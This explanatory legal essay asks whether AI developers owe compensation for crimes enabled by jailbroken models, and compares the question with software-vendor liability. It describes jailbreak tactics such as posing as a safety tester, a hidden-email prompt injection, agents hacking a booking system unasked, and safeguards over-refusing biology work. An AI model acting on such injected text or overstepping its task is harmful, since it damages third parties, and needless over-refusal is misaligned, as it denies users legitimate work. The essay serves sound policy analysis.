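# Developer Liability for Misuse Enabled by Jailbreaks of AI Models

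## Jailbreaks, misuse and the rules of civil liability

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets an AI model to produce output its safeguards should have blocked. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train their models to refuse some requests, such as those for help breaking into computers, and add further checks around the models. Determined users often get past these safeguards. If one of them then robs or injures someone, the victim may seek compensation from the company that built the model as well as from the culprit, who is usually difficult to find and even more difficult to collect money from. Whether the company should pay is a question of civil liability, the part of the law that determines when one party must compensate another. American courts have only recently begun to hear injury suits about general-purpose AI models, so the answer still depends mostly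 on older rules about careless companies, dangerous products and other people's crimes.

### An intrusion and the parties to it

In November 2026 a French-speaking operator with little technical skill spent nine days typing 1,801 orders in plain language to Hermes, an AI agent (a language model set up to carry out tasks on a computer). Hermes no longer refused harmful requests. It wrote the scanning tools, the exploits and the scripts for carrying data away, and the operator used them against more than 50 targets, mostly in Belgium, France and Switzerland. He took the customer database of one target, an insurer, after getting in through Metabase, a program for charting company data that the insurer had left exposed to the internet with a known flaw unpatched. ThreatRoundup's *A Jailbroken AI Agent Did the Hacking for an Attacker Who Couldn’t* (2026) summarizes the investigation by SOCRadar,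 a security firm that nicknamed the man BabidiGhost. SOCRadar's follow-up a week later, *BabidiGhost Metabase Takeovers* (2026), reported that he had taken over 1,093 Metabase servers in four weeks.

Several parties could have prevented the insurer's loss. The operator, who is most clearly to blame, could have stayed out of other people's servers. The developer, meaning the company that trains and releases a model, could have trained it to refuse more reliably or delayed its release until the safeguards were stronger. A deployer is a company that builds a service on a model or offers it to users. Any deployer that hosted this model could have monitored the account, since 1,801 orders in nine days leave a long record. The insurer could have installed a patch, and the maker of Metabase could have shipped the program without the flaw. The insurer's customers, who lost control of their data,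 could have done nothing to prevent the loss.

One company often fills two of these roles. OpenAI, for example, trains the models behind ChatGPT and also offers ChatGPT to the public. In other cases more parties are involved, because someone sells a tool built on a jailbroken model. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that a Russian-speaking hacker known as Trim built a commercial attack tool on jailbroken versions of Claude, Anthropic's model. A buyer of such a tool may never have to write a jailbreak.

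In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the Yale law professor Ramakrishnan describes users who jailbreak a model by presenting a harmful request as fiction or as a hypothetical, or by claiming to be running an authorized safety test. These tricks exploit gaps in the model's training. Training a model to refuse is only one safeguard against harmful help. Others include filters on inputs and outputs, account monitoring and identity checks. Ramakrishnan's examples from 2026 include Anthropic's practice of passing some sensitive queries from its Claude Fable 5 to a less capable model, and OpenAI's offer of wider access for risky security work to users who verify their identity. He calls these protections substantial but decidedly imperfect, and cites the UK's AI Security Institute, which by late 2025 had found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

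Journalists also call a model "jailbroken" when somebody has retrained it to stop refusing, which is a different operation. Retraining usually requires a copy of the model's parameters, the numbers that training produces, and the developer of an open-weight model has already made those available for anyone to download. ThreatRoundup's phrase for the Hermes agent, "stripped of its refusals", could describe either method. The difference matters in a lawsuit because a developer that runs a model on its own servers can later add a filter or close an account, while one that has published the parameters cannot take them back.

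### Four situations that are easy to confuse

In the insurer's case, a user harmed a third party, which is the central scenario for developer liability. The victim had never dealt with the developer or agreed to its terms of service, and the harm was done by a criminal who first had to defeat the developer's precautions.

Users can be harmed too. Families have sued OpenAI and the chatbot company Character.AI over suicides, and Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* counts a dozen suits against OpenAI that allege wrongful death, mental distress or a public nuisance. A jailbreak can also be involved in such harm, for instance when a user in distress disguises a question about self-harm as an argument or a story. But then the person who bypassed the safeguard is also the person harmed, and the developer had a direct relationship with them and may have months of their conversations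 on its servers.

In a prompt injection, the user is innocent, and an outsider hides instructions in material the model will read to make it act against the user. Suppose a woman asks an assistant to summarize her email, and one message contains invisible text instructing the assistant to forward her bank statements to a stranger. She hasn't bypassed any safeguard, so her complaint is closer to that of someone who bought a defective lock.

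AI agents can also cause harm that nobody asked for. Axios describes an Australian who told his agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class; the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped another customer. The intrusion by OpenAI agents into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in July 2026 is another example. No human criminal stands between the developer and the victim in these cases, so the developer loses what is probably its best defense.

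Real disputes do not always fit these categories. Ramakrishnan discusses a suit alleging, roughly, that a chatbot validated a psychotic man's belief that his mother was plotting to kill him, and that he killed her. A user harmed a third party, but the complaint is about what the chatbot volunteered, not about a jailbreak.

### How much AI-assisted crime there is

On 24 November 2026 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's computer security agency, reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that use AI. Its post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), concerned software that lets AI agents run an attack, much of it written for people who test their own defenses. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the agency attributed attackers' lower costs largely to the spread of this software together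 with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who resell access to a developer's hosted model. The agency added that none of the weaknesses under attack were new, and that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

The NCSC's statement is good evidence that AI-assisted attacks are rising, but poor evidence about jailbreaks. An attacker who runs an open model on his own machine can retrain it, so he doesn't need to trick it. A reseller's customer may still need a jailbreak, or his requests may look enough like ordinary security work to pass. So nobody can work out from the statement what share of the attacks depended on a jailbreak, or how many would have failed against better safeguards.

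American loss figures likewise do not show how swindlers got help from AI. The FBI's complaint center gave AI its own section for the first time in its report on 2025. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* gives the totals as 22,364 complaints and nearly $893 million in losses, which is about $40,000 a complaint and a little over 4 percent of all losses reported to the center that year. The true figure could well be higher, because victims often cannot tell whether a swindler used AI.

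Single operations better show what one group can now do. *AI Agents Used to Steal 600K+ Credit-Card Records* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes one operator whose agents compromised 27 organizations. The Information's *Hackers Used Claude and Grok to Fully Automate Attacks on Banks* reports that a group called CyberCartel went after more than 400 financial targets in Latin America with agents that ran on models from Anthropic, SpaceX and the Chinese lab Moonshot AI. The use of models from several suppliers matters legally.

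### What a claimant has to prove

Suppose the insurer sued the model's developer in an American court. The suit would fall under tort law, which covers civil wrongs other than breach of contract. The most likely claim would be negligence, which is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. The insurer would have to prove a duty, a breach of that duty, factual cause, proximate cause and damage.

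The first question in a negligence claim is whether the developer owed the victim a duty of care, which depends partly on the kind of harm. Everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that this duty extends to anyone whom an activity foreseeably puts at risk, and it doesn't require a contract. For purely financial loss, though, negligence law recognizes a duty only in narrow circumstances. If a jailbroken agent had shut down a hospital's equipment and a patient had died, the family could probably establish a duty. The insurer might not be able to, because it lost data and money, as most victims of online crime do. Ramakrishnan wants courts to widen the duty, so that developers must take care not to release agents that do things which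 would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person did them. The wider duty would seem to cover an agent that breaks into an insurer's server, but it is a proposal and not current law.

Breach means that the developer took less than reasonable care. Judges and juries consider expert opinion, industry practice, and whether the developer broke a safety statute. A successful jailbreak does not prove breach on its own. If testers can jailbreak every system, then even a careful developer's model will sometimes be jailbroken, so the claimant has to identify something this developer should have done but did not.

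Many claims could fail on factual causation. The claimant must show that the harm would not have happened if the developer had taken reasonable care, which here means that better safeguards would have stopped this particular user. Van der Merwe and his co-authors describe a hypothetical case in which a company releases a system without checking how people might abuse it, and a criminal uses it to build a computer worm that does millions of dollars of property damage. They stipulate that he could not have done this without the system, or if it had had reasonably effective safeguards, but a claimant in a real trial would have to prove both points. The evidence on BabidiGhost is mixed. According to ThreatRoundup, he could not find his own output files, so he presumably could not have written an exploit unaided. But anyone could download a ready-made exploit for that Metabase flaw from dozens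 of public code repositories. And if one model had refused him, he might have tried another, as CyberCartel's use of three suppliers suggests.

A more basic difficulty is finding out that a model was involved at all. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that if a criminal steals a woman's bank login with an AI system's help, she may never learn that AI was involved, let alone whose system it was. Investigators could reconstruct the attack on the insurer in such detail only because the operator had left his own server's home directory open to the internet.

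Proximate cause limits liability to harms closely enough connected to the defendant's wrong. A criminal's free choice to commit a crime can break that connection. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, it now tends to do so only if the defendant could not have foreseen the misuse, and AI companies have a hard time denying foresight when they publish warnings about misuse themselves. Some courts have nonetheless shielded gun makers from liability for plainly foreseeable crimes, partly because they thought such liability would do more social harm than good.

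Finally, the damage must be of a kind that courts compensate. The insurer can show its cleanup bills. Its customers may find it harder to prove such damage if a thief has their records but has not yet used them.

### Negligence, strict liability and product liability

A developer that took reasonable care is not liable for negligence, however bad the outcome, but under strict liability it would still owe compensation. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Weil gives the standard examples: a neighbor whose pet tiger bites off your hand must pay, and so must a company whose blasting showers you with rubble, even if both took precautions. American courts reserve this rule for activities they consider abnormally dangerous, after weighing the size of the risk, how much care can reduce it, how common the activity is and how much good it does. Weil would extend the rule to frontier AI. Courts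 probably won't do so on their own, because they rarely classify new activities as abnormally dangerous and typically don't hold a manufacturer strictly liable on this ground once the dangerous object has left its control. A hosted model stays under the developer's control, so this last objection is weaker for ChatGPT than for a model on somebody's laptop. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that strict liability is unlikely under current law as long as judges see AI as socially useful.

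Product liability is a separate set of rules for makers and sellers of defective products. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, list the three kinds of defect that American law recognizes, which are a flaw in the design, a flaw in the making of a particular item, and an inadequate warning. The injured person can sue anyone in the supply chain. Liability is strict for manufacturing flaws, so a maker can be liable for a single cracked bottle however careful it was. For design flaws, such as a weak neck shared by every bottle, many courts ask whether a better design was available, which is close to asking whether the maker was careless. A model's openness to jailbreaks looks more like a design flaw, because every copy shares it. But the claimant would first have to persuade a court that the model is a product and not a service, and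 Ramakrishnan finds that no state court has clearly resolved this even for ordinary software. He concludes that negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers at present.

Each of the 50 US states has its own tort law, and they differ on how strict product liability should be and on whether gun makers are liable for shootings. Two victims of the same jailbreak could easily get opposite results in different states. Most of BabidiGhost's targets were in Europe, where the rules differ again. A new European Union directive on defective products, which covers software, takes effect in December 2026.

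### What liability is for

The usual reasons for making someone pay are to compensate the victim, deter careless conduct, and do what is fair between the two parties. All three support making a careless driver pay for hitting a pedestrian, but they support different outcomes in a case like the insurer's.

A court that cared only about compensation would hold the developer liable, because the developer has money. If the aim is deterrence, the choice of defendant is less clear. One well-known approach puts the cost on whoever could have avoided the accident most cheaply. Gabison and Xian apply it to AI agents that fail their own users, where it favors making the provider pay because users can seldom inspect or repair an agent. When an intruder exploits a flaw that has been public for years, the cheapest remedy is surely for the insurer to patch it, and the NCSC's remark about good practice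 suggests that this is typical. But each of the 1,093 servers needed its own patch, while one improvement to a model's safeguards protects everybody at once, provided the attacker can't just switch models. Deterrence is also limited because a company cannot pay more than it owns. As van der Merwe and colleagues note, the threat of damages therefore gives it no financial reason to guard against the part of a catastrophe that exceeds its assets.

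Fairness seems to require the operator to pay, since he chose to steal, but he can't. The remaining dispute is whether a company that earns money from the model the operator misused should pay a victim who did little or nothing wrong, even if the company was careful. Ramakrishnan thinks that ideas of justice between the parties are at the core of tort law, yet he rests most of his own argument on deterrence and social benefit. One of his reasons is that for the largest risks, such as a biological catastrophe, preventing the harm plausibly matters far more than justice between two litigants. Another is that both legal doctrine and ordinary moral opinion are deeply divided about when it is fair to hold someone liable without fault.

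## Why software makers have rarely paid for security flaws

BabidiGhost reached the insurer's data through a flaw in Metabase, so the insurer might also consider suing the company that makes Metabase. The suit would probably fail. Criminals have exploited flaws in commercial software for decades, yet vendors have hardly ever had to compensate the victims. Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues noted in *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) that courts had generally not held vendors liable under product liability for attacks on their software. Several legal rules produce this result, and most of them are older than the software industry. AI developers would rely on many of the same rules, and the long argument over whether to change them for software is the closest earlier parallel to the argument about jailbreaks.

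### Obstacles to suing a vendor

The licence is usually the first obstacle for a customer who wants to sue. Software licences typically exclude responsibility for lost profits and other knock-on losses, and limit any payment to what the customer paid for the program. American courts generally enforce such terms between businesses. For example, a bug in Timberline Software's bidding program led the construction company M.A. Mortenson to bid about $1.95 million too low for a job. Timberline already knew of the bug and had sent a corrected version to some other customers. The Washington Supreme Court nonetheless decided in 2000 that the licence in the package bound Mortenson, so the company could recover at most the price of the software. The bug was not a security flaw, but the same clauses normally cover security flaws too.

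A licence doesn't bind people who never accepted it, such as the insurer's policyholders, but the economic loss rule usually prevents them from recovering for purely financial harm in negligence or product liability. Courts justify the rule mainly on the grounds that financial losses can spread from one mistake to an almost unlimited number of people, and that businesses can divide such losses among themselves by contract. After thieves stole tens of millions of card numbers from the retailer TJX, the banks that had issued the cards sued for the cost of the fraud. A federal appeals court in Boston upheld the dismissal of their negligence claim in 2009 because they had lost only money. TJX was a software user, but a software vendor could make the same argument.

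Product liability applies only to products, and vendors have long argued that they license code or provide a service rather than sell a product. Few claimants have pursued the question until a court decided it. Delta Air Lines included a product defect claim in its 2024 suit against the security company CrowdStrike but withdrew the claim before the judge ruled on it.

Courts have also been reluctant to make one party pay for another's crime. In *Huggins v. Citibank* (2003), a man sued several banks for "negligent enablement of imposter fraud" after they issued credit cards to an impostor who had applied in his name. The South Carolina Supreme Court refused to recognize the claim because it thought the connection between a card issuer and a stranger whose identity was stolen was too remote to create a duty. Some courts have since ruled differently. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), Pennsylvania's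 highest court let employees of a hospital group sue after hackers stole their tax and bank details from its computers. It held that the hackers' crime did not relieve the employer of its duty and that the economic loss rule did not block the claim. But UPMC had required its employees to provide those details, and a software vendor has no such relationship with the people whose data its customers store.

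A claimant who overcomes these obstacles must still show that the vendor was careless, and to judge that, a court needs some idea of what careful programming is. Programmers have had no standard as authoritative as the building codes structural engineers follow, and even regulators have struggled to supply one. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out a Federal Trade Commission order requiring the medical laboratory LabMD to run a reasonable data security program, because the order did not specify what the laboratory had to do.

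This last obstacle is smaller than it used to be. The US standards agency NIST published a framework of secure development practices in 2022, and engineers broadly agree that some flaws are inexcusable. The usual example is SQL injection, which is possible when a program inserts a visitor's text directly into a database command. A visitor who types part of a command can then make the database release its records. Programmers have known for more than twenty years how to prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, a precaution that a jury could easily understand.

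### The case for making vendors pay

The security expert Bruce Schneier has made the economic argument for liability since the early 2000s. An insecure program mostly costs its users and third parties money, so the vendor has little financial reason to make it safer. Suppose a flaw will cost 10,000 customers an average of $500 each, or $5 million in total, and the vendor could find it with $1 million of extra testing. If the bad publicity will cost the vendor only $200,000 in sales, skipping the tests saves it a net $800,000. Customers can seldom tell which program is safer, so they rarely have a reason to pay more for one. Liability would make the vendor count the customers' $5 million loss as its own when deciding whether to test.

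In *The Tort of Negligent Enablement of Cybercrime* (2005), the law professor Michael Rustad and the sociologist Thomas Koenig proposed that courts recognize a new tort, under which vendors would be liable when their defective software enables criminals to exploit known vulnerabilities. They drew on the law of sales, negligence in product design and the duties of property owners, who must sometimes protect visitors from foreseeable crime. They favoured a tort claim because contract law had failed, as vendors wrote the licences and customers could only accept or refuse them. But the proposal would have required judges to relax their rules on duty, third-party crime and financial loss at the same time, and judges have not adopted it as a general rule for vendors.

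Perhaps the most common objection to liability is that nobody can write a large program without bugs, so companies would be punished for something they can't avoid. Jane Chong answered this in "Bad Code", a 2013 series for the legal site Lawfare. She accepted that perfect software is impossible, but did not think this excused vendors from preventing the flaws they reasonably could or fixing the ones they knew about. Negligence law treats other imperfect activities the same way. For example, surgeons are liable for leaving a sponge inside a patient, even though they can't be expected to save every patient.

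Bryan Choi, a law professor at Ohio State University, took the objection more seriously. In *Crashworthy Code* (2019), he argued that courts would make no progress as long as they asked whether a vendor should have prevented an error, because software is too complex for a court to answer that well. He proposed that they ask instead whether the vendor had designed its system to fail safely, an approach he took from car accident law. Until the late 1960s, carmakers could argue that they had no duty to design for collisions because drivers caused them. Then, in *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), a federal appeals court allowed a suit by a driver whose steering column had struck his head in a head-on crash. General Motors had not caused the crash, but the court said that it had to take reasonable care to make crashes less harmful. Choi was writing mainly about self-driving cars, medical devices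 and other machines that can injure people, where the economic loss rule matters less, but the idea works for data too. For example, a court could ask why a compromised server held years of old files that nobody needed, rather than how the intruder got in.

Liability could also ruin small companies and deter the volunteers who write much of the open-source software that commercial products contain. Dan Geer, then chief information security officer of In-Q-Tel, a CIA-backed investment firm, proposed a way to avoid this in a 2014 speech at the Black Hat security conference. A vendor that supplied its full source code and let customers switch off any part they didn't want would owe at most a refund. Any other vendor would be liable for the damage its software caused in normal use. Geer's rule would protect most open-source volunteers without any special exemption. A small company that wanted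 to keep its code secret would get less protection and would have to buy insurance or charge more.

Vendors add that users are careless too. In the Equifax breach of 2017, intruders took data on about 147 million people through a flaw in Apache Struts, a free program that volunteers maintain. The volunteers had published a fix two months before the break-in, but Equifax had failed to install it. The company later agreed to pay at least $575 million to settle with federal and state authorities. Few people would have wanted the volunteers to pay instead, and the insurer's unpatched copy of Metabase raises the same problem. A vendor that has shipped a fix can reasonably say that it did its part. But this defense doesn't apply when criminals find the flaw before the vendor does, because users then have no fix to install.

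### The 2023 plan and its reversal

The Biden administration adopted much of the reformers' argument in its National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023. It proposed to work with Congress on a law that would stop vendors with market power from disclaiming all liability by contract and would set higher standards of care for software in high-risk settings. The plan would also protect vendors that followed secure development practices, and it would hold the company that sells a finished product responsible rather than the open-source developer of one component. The Atlantic Council's *Design questions in the software liability debate* (2024) credits the strategy with reviving a decades-old dispute. The report treats software liability as a range of possible legal structures, which helps explain why agreement on the principle didn't produce a bill Congress could pass.

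Congress never enacted the plan, and the Trump administration has abandoned it. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) writes that President Trump's March 2026 cyber strategy departs from the earlier effort to shift liability toward developers of insecure software. GovWin IQ's *Trump's Cyber Strategy Update* describes the new approach to vendor responsibility as nearly the opposite of the old one. The administration had already reversed a less ambitious Biden-era initiative to impose stricter security requirements on companies that sell software to the federal government, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), another law firm. Those requirements could have given courts a benchmark for careful development even without a liability law.

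The new strategy mentions liability once. Cybersecurity Dive quotes its promise to "streamline cyber regulations to reduce compliance burdens, address liability", and to align regulators with industry. Since the sentence is about reducing burdens on business, "address liability" more likely means limiting liability than extending it.

Senators have meanwhile proposed both reducing and increasing liability. The privacy group EPIC objected in *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement* to a bill that would reduce major technology firms' liability and states' power to take action against them. But in the fall of 2026, several senators from both parties called for makers and users of advanced AI models to face civil and criminal liability for misuse of those systems, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. They argued that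 liability would give the companies more reason to combat cyberattacks. This is Schneier's argument, and Congress may accept it for AI before it does for ordinary software.

Britain has started to reconsider as well. The government's budget of 28 October 2026 promised a consultation in 2027 on "where liability for cyber breaches should sit". Martin (2026), in *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*, calls this the first formal pledge of its kind by a British government, which has so far relied on voluntary codes. The pledge is one bullet point in a 166-page document, and ministers have not said whether they are considering lawsuits by victims, legal duties on vendors, or both. The 2025 hack of the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, which cost the British economy an estimated £1.9 billion, seems to have helped change their minds. The European Union's new directive on defective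 products already goes further.

### Two tests in the American courts

While legislators argued, two large incidents gave American judges a chance to reconsider the old rules. In May 2023 the criminal group Cl0p began exploiting an SQL injection flaw in MOVEit, a Progress Software program that organizations use to send large files. Progress did not know about the flaw, so no customer could have patched it in time. The security firm Emsisoft counted roughly 2,700 affected organizations and more than 90 million people. Most of them had probably never heard of Progress, because their pension fund or payroll company, or one of its suppliers, was the MOVEit customer.

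Hundreds of lawsuits went to one federal judge in Massachusetts, Allison Burroughs, who narrowed the case in the summer of 2025 but did not dismiss it. Grande reported in *MOVEit Data Breach MDL Advances With Slimmed Frame* (2025) that negligence claims could proceed against Progress and against four sample groups of companies that had used its program. So the judge did not treat the criminals' role, or the lack of any contract between Progress and the victims, as a complete defense at that stage, when courts assume that the facts in the complaint are true. Progress may still win at trial or, as companies in data breach cases very often do, settle before any court decides whether it was careless.

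The judge has been stricter about harm. On 6 February 2026 she ruled that suits filed before Cl0p first published data from the attack, on 15 August 2023, could not plausibly connect any harm to the breach. Bloomberg Law's *Judge Tosses All MOVEit Suits Filed Before Cl0p Published Data* (2026) lists a credit union and an insurance company among the defendants that benefited.

Similar claims are going ahead against the cloud company Snowflake, after criminals stole data belonging to at least 165 of its customers. In October 2025, a federal court in Montana let parents and students from the Los Angeles school district pursue negligence claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *Snowflake Loses Two More Bids to Dismiss Data Breach Plaintiffs* (2025). The security firm Mandiant had traced the thefts to stolen customer passwords on accounts without a second login check. The case is closer to jailbreak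 litigation than MOVEit is, because the criminals got in without exploiting a coding error. The plaintiffs essentially argue that Snowflake should have had stronger safeguards against people who misused its service.

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update to Falcon, its security program, and crashed more than 8 million Windows computers. No criminal was involved. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and put its out-of-pocket losses at more than $500 million. Delta sued in Georgia, and CrowdStrike relied on the damages cap in their contract and, as NBC Philadelphia reported, on the state's economic loss rule, which it said prevented Delta from bringing a tort claim over a breach of contract.

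On 16 May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let Delta pursue a claim of gross negligence, which means carelessness far worse than an ordinary lapse. The Star's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) reports that she was persuaded by the allegation that CrowdStrike would have caught the error if it had tried the update on a single computer. She also let Delta pursue a claim of computer trespass, based on its allegation that it had opted out of automatic updates. Delta presumably claimed gross negligence because courts in Georgia and elsewhere often refuse to let a contract excuse it.

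Delta could win the case and still recover very little. According to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*, the airline's general arguments for recovering more than the contract allows did not persuade Ellerbe. CrowdStrike's lawyer expects the contract to limit any damages to single-digit millions of dollars, less than 2 percent of what Delta says it lost. The lawyer and Microsoft also blame Delta's outdated systems and refusal of help for the length of the disruption. The two sides were still exchanging evidence in March 2026.

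Airline passengers, who had no contract with CrowdStrike, also sued it. A federal court in Texas dismissed their suit in June 2025 because a federal law on airline deregulation overrides state-law claims about airline services (CrowdStrike, 2025). That reason is specific to aviation, so the ruling leaves open whether a vendor owes anything to people outside its contracts who lose time and money when its product fails. The passengers' appeal was pending in March 2026.

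CrowdStrike has paid some of the costs of the incident without losing a case. Its *Commitments and Contingencies*, part of the annual report filed in March 2026, lists $60 million of expenses from the incident in one financial year and $118 million in the next, after insurance. The total of about $178 million excludes the concessions CrowdStrike made to keep customers. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the outage cost the largest American companies $5.4 billion. On these figures, CrowdStrike's direct expenses were about 3 percent of what its mistake cost those companies, the kind of gap Schneier complained about.

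### How a jailbreak differs from a bug

Progress identified the code behind the MOVEit flaw, rewrote it and released a patch within days of learning about the attack. It could then repeat the attackers' method to confirm that it no longer worked. That test could not rule out other flaws, and within weeks the company announced two more SQL injection flaws in the same program, but each flaw was a specific mistake that could be fixed.

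Jailbreaks exploit weaknesses that come from a model's training rather than from a faulty line of code. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring et al., 2023) reports on a July 2022 workshop that compared weaknesses in AI systems with ordinary software flaws. The participants mostly had image and voice recognition in mind, since ChatGPT did not yet exist, but most of their points apply to jailbreaks. A model's weaknesses arise from a complicated interaction between its training data and training method, so developers have trouble predicting them. A fix may require expensive retraining, may make the model worse at legitimate tasks, and may not be possible at all. Developers also can't easily confirm that a fix worked, because they can't test every input, and a model that now refuses one jailbreak may accept the same request in different words. Software developers can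 prevent SQL injection by keeping commands separate from user input, but this remedy doesn't work for a language model, which takes in its developer's instructions and the user's message as a single sequence of text.

People may not even agree on whether an AI system has a weakness. Musser and colleagues give the example of a person wearing sunglasses in front of a face recognition camera, who could be attacking the system or just wearing them because of the sun. An SQL injection flaw is a flaw no matter who finds it, but an explanation of how a poison works may be fine for a crime novelist and dangerous for someone who wants to hurt another person.

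These differences weaken some arguments for vendor liability when applied to AI. Rustad and Koenig's proposal concerned known vulnerabilities. That limit is useful for software because a vendor that ignores a bug report is easy to tell apart from one that fixes it, but every AI developer knows that people can jailbreak its models, so the limit doesn't distinguish between developers. Siva Kumar and his co-authors raised the same difficulty with a consumer drone that crashes after someone fools its image recognition. They asked whether the manufacturer was negligent to use the best available system if even that system makes errors an attacker can exploit, and they found no industry standard that would let a court answer. Musser and colleagues expected developers in this position to keep systems with known weaknesses online and try to limit the damage. Choi's approach suits that situation better,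 since a court could ask what the developer did after a safeguard failed, such as whether anyone was monitoring the account.

AI developers have a weaker excuse than software vendors in one respect. Progress Software had to rely on thousands of customers to install its patch, but a company that runs a model on its own servers can't blame users for failing to update.

A software bug usually harms the organization that runs the software, which has accepted a licence, or people whose data that organization holds. The victim of a jailbreak is also typically a stranger to the developer, so the developer cannot use its terms of service as a defense. The insurer would thus avoid the problem that defeated Mortenson and may yet defeat most of Delta's claim. But it would have more trouble than the MOVEit victims connecting its loss to the defendant. Those victims can show that thieves took their data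 from Progress's program, whereas the insurer's intruder used the AI model as a tool to take data from Metabase.

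## How far jailbreaks can be prevented, and at what cost

Whether a developer took reasonable care depends on what a careful developer could have done about jailbreaks. No model resists all jailbreaks, but some models are far harder to jailbreak than others. Developers usually combine several safeguards, so that an attacker who gets past one still has to get past the next. Each safeguard uses computing power, slows responses, reduces privacy or causes over-refusal, in which the model refuses a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one.

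### Refusal training and filters

The most basic safeguard is refusal training, in which the developer rewards the model for declining harmful requests. This adds almost nothing to the cost of answering each question, but a persistent user can often get the model to comply anyway. After a researcher posted an apparent jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic told SecurityWeek that nearly all language models have this weakness. The company added that its strongest protections are separate systems, which keep working even when the model complies with a harmful request.

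Those systems are classifiers, smaller AI models that read a conversation and block it if it looks dangerous. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's design. The researchers started from a "constitution", a set of written rules about which content is harmful and which is acceptable, and used it to generate many training examples. They then trained one classifier to read the user's prompt and another to read the answer as the model writes it, so the system can cut a dangerous answer short. When a new threat appears, the developer can rewrite the rules and retrain the classifiers without changing the main model.

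This system increased the computation needed to run the model by 23 percent and refused 0.38 percent of ordinary traffic, according to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which presents its successor. The newer system first checks every conversation with a linear probe, a simple calculation on numbers the main model has already produced while writing its answer. The probe adds almost no computation and sends about 5.5 percent of traffic to a full classifier. The classifier reads the answer together with the question, because an answer that seems innocent alone may look harmful alongside the request.

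The new system uses 3.5 percent of the computing power that the older design needed. If the older design really added 23 percent to the cost of running a model, the new one adds less than 1 percent. Anthropic tested it on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month, without letting it block anything, and found that it would have refused 0.05 percent of queries, or one in 2,000. Some of those queries were presumably harmful, so the share refused by mistake would have been lower.

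### Testing the filters

To measure robustness, Anthropic offered bounties to people who could defeat the filters. Participants looked for a single method to extract detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An automated grader compared the answers with those of a model without safeguards. Cunningham and colleagues counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced at least half as much relevant detail as that model on more than five questions, and as a universal jailbreak if it did so on all eight. They tested four versions of the filters.

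| Version | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then a better one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

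Participants reported spending an average of 27 hours on each of the four universal jailbreaks of the 2025 design. The only high-risk vulnerability in the final version took 30 hours to find, out of about 1,700 hours of testing.

The zeros in the table don't show that a version is impossible to jailbreak. Experts working outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for the third version, although they needed automated tools and a lot of effort. The counts are also too small to show that the final version is the most robust. If it were as easy to break as the 2025 design, 198,000 attempts would produce three or four high-risk vulnerabilities on average, but would produce one or none about 12 percent of the time. The same calculation for the third version gives nearly 50 percent.

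The savings in computing are much better established. Refusals also fell, but the rebuilt 2025 design already refused far less than the original's 0.38 percent, so most of the improvement probably came from adjusting the old system rather than from the new one. All the authors work at Anthropic, and they tested only questions about weapons of mass destruction, which few people have a good reason to ask in detail.

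### Harmless requests that look harmful

Over-refusal is a bigger problem in fields where experts and criminals ask for the same things. A security consultant testing a bank's defenses and a thief may both need working exploits. Anthropic therefore divides cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 into four groups. Its classifiers are meant to block requests that mainly help attackers, such as those for ransomware, and high-risk work that professionals do every day, such as penetration testing. They block some lower-risk requests and are meant to allow ordinary debugging and patching.

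The classifiers can't sort requests perfectly, so Anthropic deliberately blocks some that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A wider margin catches more attacks, including some jailbreaks that make a dangerous request look slightly safer, but it also turns away more legitimate users. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions at its launch in June. That figure isn't directly comparable with one query in 2,000, because a session can contain many queries, but the burden on users was clearly heavier.

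Biologists were affected more severely because Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, including many everyday questions about symptoms and lab results. In August it released a retrained classifier that reduced these interventions by about 85 percent, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The system still sent questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, which made Fable 5 unsuitable for professional drug development. Legitimate drug research can look alarming. For example, scientists developed the blood pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic estimated that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months.

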